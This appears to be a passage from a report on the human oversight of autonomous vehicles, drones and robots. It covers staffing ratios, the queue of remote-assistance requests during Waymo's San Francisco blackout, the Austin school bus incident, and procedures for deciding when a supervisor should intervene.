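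The car's message had the strongest influence on participants' decisions. When a car asked for help, participants sent help 92 percent of the time, and when it did not ask, they left it alone 94 percent of the time. The experiment provides little evidence of how well they would have done if a car had wrongly reported that all was well. A company that wants to know this has to include such cars in its test.

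The test also has to use the display the staff will have. Removing one coloured border changed how often people intervened, so a ratio that passes with one display may fail with another.

### Four aircraft and a hundred robots

NASA's Langley Research Center, working with the Florida Institute of Technology, reached a lower number for aircraft. According to Aerospace America, the researchers flew five drones at once, with each supervisor monitoring only one. They then simulated supervising several aircraft and asked operators what they thought of the display. When operators saw still mock-ups of a screen with 10 aircraft, they worried that they would pay much less attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to 10 would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display.

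The often-repeated conclusion that more than four aircraft would be a problem comes from Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation. Michael Politowicz of NASA, one of the researchers, said the number depends on what the operator has to do. Opinions about still pictures are useful for designing a screen, but they can't show how many problems a supervisor would miss. The evidence for a limit of four is therefore much weaker than the Coventry evidence for five to seven.

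At the other extreme, researchers from Oregon State University and elsewhere studied one person commanding about 100 ground robots and drones. The trials took place at US Army urban training sites, in a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker's *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) reports that the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Julie Adams, who led the work, as saying that each period of overload lasted only a few minutes.

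The commander selected a "play" for the robots to carry out and could make small adjustments to it, much as a quarterback does in American football, Adams explained to engineers.scot (2024). The commander did not steer individual robots. Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes. These reports, together with physical measurements in the final exercise, could pick up short peaks that a single questionnaire at the end would have averaged out.

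| Number | What the person dealt with | The person's task | What the researchers judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aircraft | Individual aircraft | Monitor flights and deal with emergencies | Operators' opinions of the display |
| 5 to 7 cars | Individual cars | Notice problems and hand them over | Awareness and correct handovers |
| 100 robots | Groups carrying out plays | Choose and adjust plays | Completed missions and workload |

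The three numbers count different things, because a swarm commander keeps track of groups instead of single robots. If someone paused the swarm exercise and asked where robot 63 was, the commander would probably not know. That would not matter in most missions, but not knowing where an air taxi with passengers was would be a serious failure.

The standard of success differs for the same reason. Completed missions are the right test for a force that can accept losses, but an airline could not call a day successful after losing one aircraft. Completed missions are therefore little evidence of whether one person could keep 100 separate vehicles safe.

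The number also depends on how often the cars need attention. In the Coventry experiment, five cars together produced a doubtful stop about every two minutes. If each car instead needed attention once in 10 hours, five cars would produce one request every two hours. The supervisor could handle many more requests than that, but might no longer be watching closely when one came. Still mock-ups have no event rate, which is another reason not to treat four as a measured limit.

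*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that some companies propose having one remote operator supervise more than 30 vehicles. The Coventry result is strong evidence against such a plan if the operator has to notice problems on 30 screens, but it hardly applies if the vehicles stop safely and request help, because then nobody is watching the screens.

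### A test protocol

An organisation can design its own test to avoid the weaknesses of these studies. The participants should be the people who will do the job, with the same training and display they will have at work. The company with survey drones should also test ratios on both sides of the one it wants, using three, five and seven drones, to find where performance starts to fall. Aerospace Testing International reports that Wisk Aero, an air taxi developer, and NASA simulated one supervisor managing three autonomous aircraft, Wisk's target ratio. Passing at the target ratio alone can't show whether the supervisor had plenty of capacity left or was close to the limit.

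#### Event rate

Ordinary requests should arrive as often as they will in service. In the earlier calculation, each drone needed help once every 680 seconds, so five drones would make a request about every 136 seconds. The company should run some sessions at that rate, some at twice that rate, and some in which almost nothing happens. It should report the busy and quiet sessions separately.

#### Rare failures

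Serious failures are the hardest part to test because a convincing result needs many of them. If supervisors miss 5 percent of serious failures, the chance that they notice 59 in a row is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent. The company needs about 60 failures with no misses before it can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. If supervisors miss one, the company needs 93 failures in all. A trial with 10 failures and no misses is consistent with a true miss rate as high as about 26 percent.

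If a real failure occurred every 100 hours, waiting for 60 of them would take 6,000 hours, which is too long. But putting 60 failures into a few afternoons would teach people to expect them. A compromise is to have 20 supervisors each work three long sessions, with one serious failure at a different time in each. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, so the company should also check whether most of them come from one or two people.

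#### Shift length

The Coventry trials lasted 15 minutes and NASA's recordings last 10, while a real shift lasts hours. The company should make at least some sessions as long as a real shift, with the usual breaks, and schedule some failures in the last hour or after a long quiet period. Repeatedly stopping a long session for questions would keep people alert, so the company should save most SAGAT questions for separate, shorter sessions.

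#### Surprise events

Some problems should be of a kind that nobody has mentioned in training:

- Two drones need urgent help in the same minute.
- A video feed freezes on a picture that looks normal.
- The software reports a healthy battery on a drone that is losing power.
- A colleague leaves, and two more drones arrive on the supervisor's screen.

A surprise works only once per person, and people talk to each other afterwards, so the company should give different supervisors different surprises and keep a few for later tests.

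#### Pass marks set in advance

The company should write down what counts as a pass before the first session. Otherwise, people who want the ratio approved can choose whichever measure came out well. The pass marks below are examples for five survey drones, and another organisation would need its own.

| Measure | Example pass mark | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious failures noticed in time | More than 95 percent, within two minutes | A drone may have four minutes before it can't return safely, and helping it takes 80 seconds |
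| Correct answers when the task stops | No more than 10 percentage points below the result with three drones | Some loss is acceptable if supervisors still notice failures in time |
| Needless interventions | No more than one an hour | Each one takes attention from the other four drones |
| Workload | No supervisor reports overload for more than five minutes at a time | Longer periods leave no capacity for a second problem |

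The company should decide how large a fall in performance it can accept when an operator moves from three drones to five, and approve five only if the results rule out a larger fall. If the limit is 10 points and the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 2 to 18 points, the five-drone workload does not meet the standard, even though the average fall is exactly 10, because the true fall could plausibly be larger. Requiring only "no significant difference from three drones" is a poor standard because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference and is therefore easier to pass.

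Where there are enough data, each supervisor should have to meet the pass marks, because a good average can hide one person who misses a third of all failures. If supervisors fail the test with five drones each, the company can try four, or change the display and test again with new surprises. It should include the failed attempt when it reports the result, because a ratio tested enough times will eventually pass by luck.

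## Staffing for many requests at the same moment

A company whose staff answer requests from a whole fleet has to know how many people it needs when many requests arrive at once. On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked lorry or a closed lane, so the requests are spread out. But a power cut or a flood can make hundreds of cars request help within minutes. An average ratio, such as Waymo's 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, doesn't show how long those cars would wait.

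### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it can go. The car waits at the junction until the request is dealt with, so a slow answer can block a road.

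Waymo (2026) gave the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble with them. At about 3 pm, the company began sending cars back to their depots because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

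Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96 percent of these the car drove on by itself. The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the number of manual retrievals at 63 or more. The filing's figure is for stops, and many cars stopped more than once, so the SFCTA's summary overstates the number of cars when it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

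*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews and public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline had become a second overloaded queue. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because suspending rides doesn't clear cars off the street.

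#### The company's explanation and its critics

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many confirmation requests came at once that a backlog formed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

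Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. Somebody may have to free one particular car before the rest can move. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith argues that this is difficult if a company treats each car as independent. He also speculates that poor sorting of requests could cause delays that lead to further delays, beyond what the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo's software change should mean fewer stopped cars, but it doesn't help agents decide which car to free first.

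### How a queue forms

A comfortable staffing level can quickly become inadequate. In this example, 3,000 vehicles are on the road, and 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request. A vehicle that requests help stops until an agent has answered. The 30 seconds and all the request rates here are invented.

One agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so 70 agents can answer 8,400. At one request per vehicle-hour, the fleet sends about 3,000 an hour, which keeps an average of 25 agents, or about 36 percent, busy at any moment. If the requests are unrelated, more than 40 agents are needed only about 0.2 percent of the time. A manager might well decide from these figures that 70 agents were too many.

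Now suppose a power cut raises the rate to four requests for every hour a vehicle spends driving. The full fleet would send 12,000 requests an hour, which is 3,600 more than the agents can answer, so a queue forms. It doesn't grow without limit, because a stopped vehicle sends no new requests. It levels off when the vehicles still driving send exactly as many requests as the agents can answer:

- Vehicles driving: 8,400 ÷ 4 = 2,100
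- Vehicles stopped: 3,000 − 2,100 = 900
- Vehicles waiting for an agent: 900 − 70 already getting help = 830
- Wait for each new request: 830 ÷ 140 answers a minute = 5.9 minutes

The number of stopped vehicles would rise quickly, to nearly 600 after 15 minutes and nearly 800 after half an hour. A vehicle drives for 15 minutes on average between requests, and in each 15-minute period the gap between the number of stopped vehicles and 900 shrinks by about 63 percent.

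The San Francisco blackout affected only part of the fleet, but a local emergency can still overload a shared pool of agents. If 829 vehicles are in the blackout and the other 2,171 each send one request an hour, the agents have time for 6,229 requests an hour from the blackout area. The 829 vehicles would reach that limit if each requested help about every eight minutes, which is plausible for a car that meets a dark signal every few blocks. Beyond that limit, cars in other cities would also wait longer.

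The example is too optimistic because it assumes that a stopped car doesn't hold up other cars. If stopped cars caused jams that raised the rate from four requests an hour to six, only 1,400 cars would still be driving, and the wait would rise to almost 11 minutes.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Letting the vehicles decide

A company can set its cars to stop requesting confirmation during a surge. If three of the four hourly requests in the example were about dark signals, dropping those three would immediately return the load to normal.

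But the confirmations were meant to catch mistakes, and the company would be dropping them when junctions are at their most chaotic. The three requests add up to 9,000 an hour across the fleet. If agents had been catching an error in one of every thousand requests, the cars would make nine more errors an hour. A company should find out how often its agents refuse such requests before it removes the confirmations.

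A rule for blackouts also doesn't help when cars get stuck for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes how dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November when several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

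#### Answering once for many vehicles

If 50 cars send requests about the same dark signal, an agent could answer once and the software could send the answer to all of them. Suppose the 9,000 hourly requests about signals concern 300 junctions, and each answer stays valid for 10 minutes. The agents would give 1,800 answers about signals an hour instead of 9,000. Including the 3,000 other requests, they would be busy 57 percent of the time.

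One wrong answer could reach every car at the junction. The method is also safe only for facts that stay true for a while. "This signal has no power" can stay true for 10 minutes, but "the junction is clear" may be false by the time the next car arrives.

#### Putting the most urgent requests first

Ranking requests by urgency shortens the wait for urgent ones, though the queue stays the same length. Suppose one request in 10 is urgent, for example because the car is blocking a fire engine. With 70 agents each taking 30 seconds per request, one becomes free about every 0.4 seconds, so an urgent request at the front of the queue would wait less than a second instead of 5.9 minutes. The wait for the others would rise only to 6.6 minutes.

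Somebody or something has to recognise the urgent cases, though. A car stuck behind two others may not detect the ambulance behind it, and the dispatchers who knew about the ambulance were on hold. The ranking therefore needs to include calls from the emergency services, and it should put the car at the front of a jam ahead of those it is blocking. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems. SFCTA's summary doesn't explain how the system ranks them.

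#### Keeping staff in reserve

Answering 12,000 requests an hour takes 100 agents working without a pause. Keeping them below 70 percent utilization, the level at which drone operators began to do worse, would take 143 agents, about twice the number on duty. Bilal Mahmood, a member of San Francisco's governing board, said Waymo needs to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

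Paying 73 people to wait for a rare event is expensive, and they would get little practice. Staff on call at home cost less but start later. If they took half an hour to log in, nearly 800 vehicles would already have stopped. Training people from other teams, such as customer support, avoids some of the cost, but passengers will also be calling customer support during a blackout.

#### Withdrawing the fleet

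At four requests an hour, 70 agents can keep only about 2,100 vehicles driving, whatever the company does. Another 70 are getting help, and the remaining 830 are stopped. If the company withdraws those vehicles early, they can park at the kerb instead of waiting in junctions.

Suspending the service at the first sign of trouble, as Koopman wanted, would first disrupt passengers' trips. A Waymo manager told the hearing that the company had not immediately cancelled trips because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. Cars returning to the depot also have to cross junctions where the traffic lights are out, where they may request more help, and the depot may have no power to charge them. The service would sometimes stop for a problem that passes in 10 minutes.

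Waiting does more harm as the queue builds. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests surged. In the example, even a 15-minute wait for a senior manager's approval would leave nearly 600 vehicles stopped. The person who gets the surge alert should therefore have the authority to stop new trips, and the company can decide afterwards whether to recall the whole fleet.

### How a queue shortens each look

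The cheapest way to clear a queue is to spend less time on each request. If the agents in the example took 20 seconds instead of 30, they could answer 12,600 requests an hour and the queue would nearly disappear. An agent who can see hundreds of cars waiting will probably hurry without being told to, especially if the employer measures speed. Motional told Senator Markey in a letter that it evaluates agents partly on how quickly they connect to a car and resolve its request.

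An agent who answers 10 seconds faster may not look at the side road or notice that the picture has frozen. If one in 10 hurried answers failed and the car had to send another request, the load would rise to about 13,300 requests an hour and the queue would return. A wrong answer that the car acts on is worse. One such answer led a Waymo car past a stopped school bus.

Direct evidence on how backlogs affect remote agents is hard to find. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, draws on hospital studies instead. In one, mortality was highest when each nurse had eight patients and fell as the number dropped towards four. In another, survival in intensive care fell significantly when nurses' workload score passed a certain threshold. Nursing is very different from responding to a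 car's request, so these studies support a general worry about overload but can't be used to set a workload limit for remote staff.

A company can check its own records for the effect by having someone recheck a sample of answers from quiet and busy hours without knowing which is which. If the answers from busy hours contain more errors, the planning figure of 30 seconds should be adjusted to allow enough time to answer properly.

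### Setting ratios and planning for disruption

MITRE's report, which draws on visits to two operations centres and on practice in other industries, concludes that no single ratio of staff to vehicles suits every company. Assigning each agent a fixed set of vehicles takes more people than a shared queue but gives closer oversight of each vehicle. Companies can also combine the two by giving a small team its own group of vehicles and a shared queue for them. This might have helped in San Francisco, since a team responsible for one district is more likely to notice that its cars are blocking each other.

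Rudin and colleagues describe two ways to set the ratio of vehicles to staff. A company can measure how much of the time its staff are overloaded and reduce the number of vehicles until that share is acceptable, or it can add vehicles per person until failures appear and stay near that point. The second method would miss a weakness like Waymo's if it were tried only on ordinary days. The 70 agents in the example could keep up with ordinary requests from about 8,000 vehicles but fall behind with 3,000 in a power cut, so the trial has to include a simulated blackout. The report also recommends training staff for several incidents at once and keeping floating staff who can move between teams, as a Los Angeles hospital group does with nurses.

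For larger disruptions, it recommends a written continuity plan that covers when to activate it, who does what, how work moves to another site, how quickly that site must be ready and how normal service resumes. Staff who know one city's streets may give less consistent help in another, so experienced local staff should brief them.

A second site provides a backup if the first one fails, but it adds little capacity in a surge if its agents are already answering the same queue. Even a company with a network like Waymo's, which had four centres in two countries by February 2026, still needs spare agents for surges.

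### What companies would not disclose

May Mobility declined to tell Senator Markey how often its vehicles request help, calling the figure confidential and saying that the numbers were not comparable between companies. Waymo also withheld its figure. It said that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but that the raw number is not material to how well the cars drive.

MITRE's report partly supports that argument. Two companies could run identical cars, but only one company's cars might ask permission before crossing a double yellow line to get around a blocked lane. That company would record many more requests and might be running the safer service, so the number of requests is a poor measure of safety.

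The count still matters for judging whether a company has enough staff, as the worked example shows. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, whose drone experiments measured wait times, saw the outage as a reason to regulate remote assistance.

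San Francisco wants the number, length and location of stops so it can judge companies' emergency plans. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported on 9 January that Waymo was withholding even the total, which the company released three weeks later. At the March hearing, Waymo still would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic. The total doesn't show how bad the delays were, because a two-minute stop and a 50-minute stop each count once.

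MITRE's report proposes measuring how long each vehicle stays in the road after an unplanned stop, and publishing the distribution of those times instead of the number that exceed some threshold. A company could release the distribution for its worst hour of the year without revealing how often its cars request help. The times would include delays from cars blocking each other, which a staffing ratio leaves out.

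## Deciding whether to intervene

A supervisor who picks up a request, or notices something odd on a screen, must decide whether to act. Many vehicles that seem to be in trouble recover by themselves, and an instruction based on a poor understanding of the scene can leave a vehicle worse off than no instruction.

### Four errors

Suppose a delivery robot stops halfway across the entrance to a car park. The supervisor can make four different errors, and incomplete information can cause any of them.

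- The supervisor misses a needed intervention. A lorry is reversing towards the robot, but the status line reads "waiting", as it does at every kerb, and nothing on the screen shows the lorry.
- The supervisor comes too late. The lorry is in view, but the supervisor has not looked at this robot for ten minutes and has to work out which way it can move. Regaining awareness can take minutes, and the lorry will arrive in seconds.
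- The supervisor intervenes needlessly. There is no lorry, and the robot is letting a pedestrian pass. The screen shows the stop without the reason for it, so the supervisor steps in, much as people watching only three cars did in the Coventry experiment.
- The supervisor gives a wrong instruction. The lorry is real and there is time to act, but the camera faces forwards. The supervisor tells the robot to reverse, and a cyclist is standing behind it.

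With the same information, a supervisor can only trade missed interventions for needless ones. Better information can reduce both.

Some of these errors don't show up in ordinary logs. A needless intervention often looks like a success because the vehicle moves off afterwards, as it would have done anyway, and a late intervention is still logged as a response.

A wrong instruction can also create a new danger. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Waymo car that drove through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. There were no reports of injuries.

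### The school bus in Austin

On 3 March, the NTSB released a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), with more detail about the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side, were extended. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. Texas law requires drivers approaching a bus with these signals to stop and stay stopped.

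An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The stationary Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

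#### What nobody has established

Investigators have not established why the agent gave the wrong answer. The preliminary report doesn't mention how busy the agent was, how long the answer took or what the agent could see, and nothing published so far links the error to workload. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far, since the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The investigation opened in January 2026, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report 12 to 24 months after that, so it is unlikely before 2027.

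The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised the possibility of a slow connection. Ordinary signal delay seems an unlikely explanation, because it lasts a fraction of a second and the car stood in front of the bus long enough for four others to pass. A frozen video or an old still image could have misled the agent, but there is no public evidence of either.

The wording of the question was risky whatever the investigators find. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that it is another kind of bus, that the lights are off, or that the agent can't see any lights. Only the lights being off comes close to a reason for driving on, and even then the agent would need to have seen them clearly.

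#### The promise to ignore dangerous advice

All seven companies assured Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo promised in its letter that its car would refuse unsafe path suggestions.

In Austin, the agent supplied a fact about the bus instead of a path, so an open lane ahead would not have contradicted it. To catch the mistake, the car's software would have had to give its own reading of the bus's signals priority over the agent's answer. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, cites school buses as an apparent exception to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice.

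The software's handling of school buses was already in doubt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a defect that let cars stopped for a school bus set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the agent's wrong answer.

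On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified happened after the fix. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

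The companies present the remote agent and the car's software as two layers of protection. If both are unreliable around school buses, the second layer adds much less safety than it seems to.

### How novices and experts time an intervention

How well people know a machine affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about AI and robotics, and five had substantial experience with the simulator or the field.

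Participants watched a map and camera feeds, and could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers used recordings of the robot, so everyone saw the same events until they intervened. In each tunnel, the robot had a planned failure, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Afterwards, the researchers ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and measured how much of the tunnel the robot explored.

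Novices intervened significantly earlier than the intermediate group (p = 0.0016) and the experts (p = 0.0028). They reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot standing still near a wall. More experienced participants gave the robot longer to recover. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved the problem in that time. Looking back on one tunnel, even an expert thought the robot might have corrected itself if given a little longer.

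The experts also gave better instructions. They pointed the robot away from the trouble spot, while people in the other two groups often pointed it in an unhelpful direction and caused detours. The robot covered more area after help from the experts or the intermediate group than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13).

In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made its one serious mistake near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected the mistake.

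Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, experts at 6.8 and the intermediate group at 4.17, although only 19 people gave ratings. If an organisation lets its most confident supervisors act alone, some of them may be among its least skilled.

Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. That approach would work for problems the robot can detect, such as being stuck. In the third tunnel, it was moving freely in the wrong direction and would have had no reason to ask.

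The results are less certain than the p-values suggest. Each person contributed four interventions, but the degrees of freedom show that the analysis treated all 108 as independent. They also imply that the comparison with the unaided robot rests on a single run in each tunnel. Every tunnel contained a failure, so the experiment can't show how often people interrupt a robot that has no problem. Each participant watched only one robot and had no other task, whereas a supervisor of eight can seldom spend 20 seconds waiting to see whether one recovers.

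### When supervision costs more than it saves

Whether a supervisor's interventions do more good than harm depends on how often the vehicles would fail, how many failures the supervisor prevents and how much harm a needless interruption does. In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 episodes in which something looks unusual. Left alone, the vehicles would fail in 20 of them. The supervisor prevents 16 of those failures, or 80 percent, and needlessly interrupts 49 of the other 980 episodes, or 5 percent.

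A failure causes a loss of 10 units. The table compares the total loss with and without supervision, first when a needless interruption causes a loss of 1 unit and then when it causes a loss of 4.

| | No supervision | Interruption costs 1 | Interruption costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of failures | 20 × 10 = 200 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Cost of needless interruptions | 0 | 49 × 1 = 49 | 49 × 4 = 196 |
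| Total | 200 | 89 | 236 |

The same decisions by the supervisor more than halve the total loss in one case and increase it in the other. Let *C* be the loss from a needless interruption. The total loss is 40 + 49*C* with supervision and 200 without it, so supervision breaks even when *C* is 160 ÷ 49, or about 3.3. In general, supervision helps when the number of failures prevented, times the loss from each, exceeds the number of needless interruptions, times the loss from each.

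The break-even point falls as the vehicles improve. Suppose only five episodes in 1,000 would now end in failure and the supervisor is as good as before. The supervisor catches four of the five failures and wrongly interrupts about 50 of the other 995 episodes. Supervision is now worthwhile only if a needless interruption does less than 0.8 units of harm. If an organisation keeps its old rules for intervening as its vehicles improve, its supervisors may start to do more harm than good.

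Wrong instructions lower the break-even cost too. In the earlier example of 20 failures, if two of the 16 rescues go wrong and two of the 49 needless interruptions cause new failures, there are eight failures instead of four. Supervision then costs 80 + 49*C*, and the break-even cost drops from about 3.3 to about 2.4.

Interruptions vary greatly in how much harm they do. Stopping a delivery robot for ten seconds does almost none, but stopping a truck in a freeway lane could cause a crash. An interruption also takes the supervisor's attention from the other vehicles, so the same action does more harm when one person is supervising eight. For supervision to be worthwhile, the savings from intervening must also cover the supervisor's pay.

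A quick check before intervening can reduce the total loss in the bad case. Suppose the supervisor checks before each of the 65 interventions, and each check adds 0.2 units of loss without disturbing the vehicle. The checks prevent 40 of the 49 needless interruptions but also lead the supervisor to ignore one real failure. Five failures then account for 50 units, the checks for 13, and the nine remaining needless interruptions, at 4 units each, for 36. The total is 99 units, compared with 236 without the checks.

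### A procedure for intervening

Koopman's slides list five steps for safe remote help. First, the machine recognises a situation it can't handle and reduces the risk. Second, it calls for help over a reliable link. Third, a skilled person is available to answer. Fourth, that person becomes aware of the situation. Fifth, they have the authority to act or can pass the case to someone who does. An organisation can turn these steps into rules for its supervisors and software.

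#### Put the vehicle in a safe holding state

In a holding state, a vehicle can wait without the danger growing, so the supervisor has time to think and a late answer does less harm. The Waymo car in Austin was already in a holding state because it had stopped in front of the bus.

No holding state is safe forever, so each needs a condition that ends it.

| System | Possible holding state | When it stops being safe |
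|---|---|---|
| Driverless car facing a school bus | Stay stopped | An ambulance needs the lane |
| Driverless truck on a freeway | Pull off the road | There is no shoulder or exit within reach |
| Survey drone | Circle at a safe height | The battery nears the level needed to get home |
| Software agent editing shared files | Pause before the next change | Other people need the half-finished files |

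The usual holding state can be the wrong one. Koopman describes a driverless Cruise car that pulled over after a collision, dragging a pedestrian who was trapped underneath. The car had alerted its remote centre but did not wait for an answer. Staying still can also be dangerous. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo car got stuck during a shooting in Austin while balancing two objectives.

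Waymo's letter says its cars pull over when they detect a collision, even if no agent has confirmed it. This protects passengers if the connection fails, but the letter doesn't explain how a car would rule out a trapped pedestrian. After a collision with a person, the safer default is to stay still until someone has checked under the car.

#### Check four things before acting

A supervisor can run through a few questions in seconds if the screen shows the answers:

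1. Is this the right vehicle, and how old is the picture?
2. What will the vehicle do if nobody intervenes?
3. How long can it safely stay as it is?
4. What fact would make this instruction wrong, and is it visible?

The last question is the most useful for catching wrong instructions. Before telling a car to pass a school bus, the agent would have to look for a flashing light or an extended stop arm. If the agent can't see that side of the bus, it can't yet give the instruction.

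The organisation can use its records to decide how long a supervisor should wait for a vehicle to recover. If 90 of every 100 stalls of a certain kind clear within 20 seconds and only three more clear in the next minute, supervisors should normally wait 20 seconds and then step in. This rule helps novices wait more like experts do. It should apply only while the vehicle is in a safe holding state.

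#### Send the evidence with the question

A vehicle's request should include the information the supervisor needs to answer it. For a request about a school bus, that means a few seconds of recent video, the time it was taken, and a close view of the lights and stop arms. A still image is a poor choice for flashing lights because it may be taken between flashes.

The request should ask about one fact at a time. "Is this a school bus?" and "Is any red light flashing or any stop arm out?" are easier to answer correctly than one question that combines them, and a "No" to either has only one meaning. The screen should also state what the vehicle will do after each answer, so that an agent who reads "No: the car will drive past the bus" has a reason to look again.

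It is harder to decide whether to show the software's guess. The guess can alert the supervisor to something they missed, but it also makes automation bias more likely. Showing the video first, taking the supervisor's answer and then revealing the guess keeps the two judgements separate.

#### Accept "I cannot tell"

A supervisor who can only answer "Yes" or "No" has to guess when the situation is unclear. A third answer, "I cannot tell", should keep the vehicle in its holding state and send the question to someone with more time, a better view or more experience.

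How sure a supervisor needs to be depends on how much harm each choice could do. Let *q* be the chance that the signals are off, *H* the harm from passing a bus that is loading children and *W* the harm from waiting another minute. Driving on is the better choice only if (1 − *q*) × *H* is less than *W*. If *H* is 1,000 times *W*, the agent should be more than 99.9 percent sure before answering "No". An agent who is 95 percent sure would feel confident but should still answer "I cannot tell".

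People will use the third answer, "I cannot tell", only if it doesn't count against them. According to Waymo's letter, the company measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and immediately decertifies any agent who makes a mistake until they complete remedial training. Those rules discourage carelessness, but being timed could push an unsure agent to guess quickly. The organisation should score "I cannot tell" as correct when the evidence was unclear. It can mix in some clear scenes to find out whether anyone is using the answer to avoid work.

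#### Get a second opinion on irreversible steps

Some instructions leave no chance to correct a mistake, such as telling a car to drive past children who may be crossing or to move after it has hit someone. The extreme case is an order to fire at a wrongly identified aircraft. Before the system acts on such an instruction, a second person should answer without seeing the first person's answer.

Suppose two agents each mistakenly report that a bus's signals are off for 1 in every 100 buses whose signals are on. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 buses. But if half of the errors come from something they share, such as a frozen video, both will be wrong about once in 200. A second opinion is therefore much more useful if the second agent has another camera view or a newer picture.

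The extra work is small if the rule covers few requests. If two percent of requests need a second answer that takes as long as the first, the total workload rises by two percent. In a surge, these requests could wait a long time for a second person, so they need a high place in the queue.

#### Let the machine check the instruction

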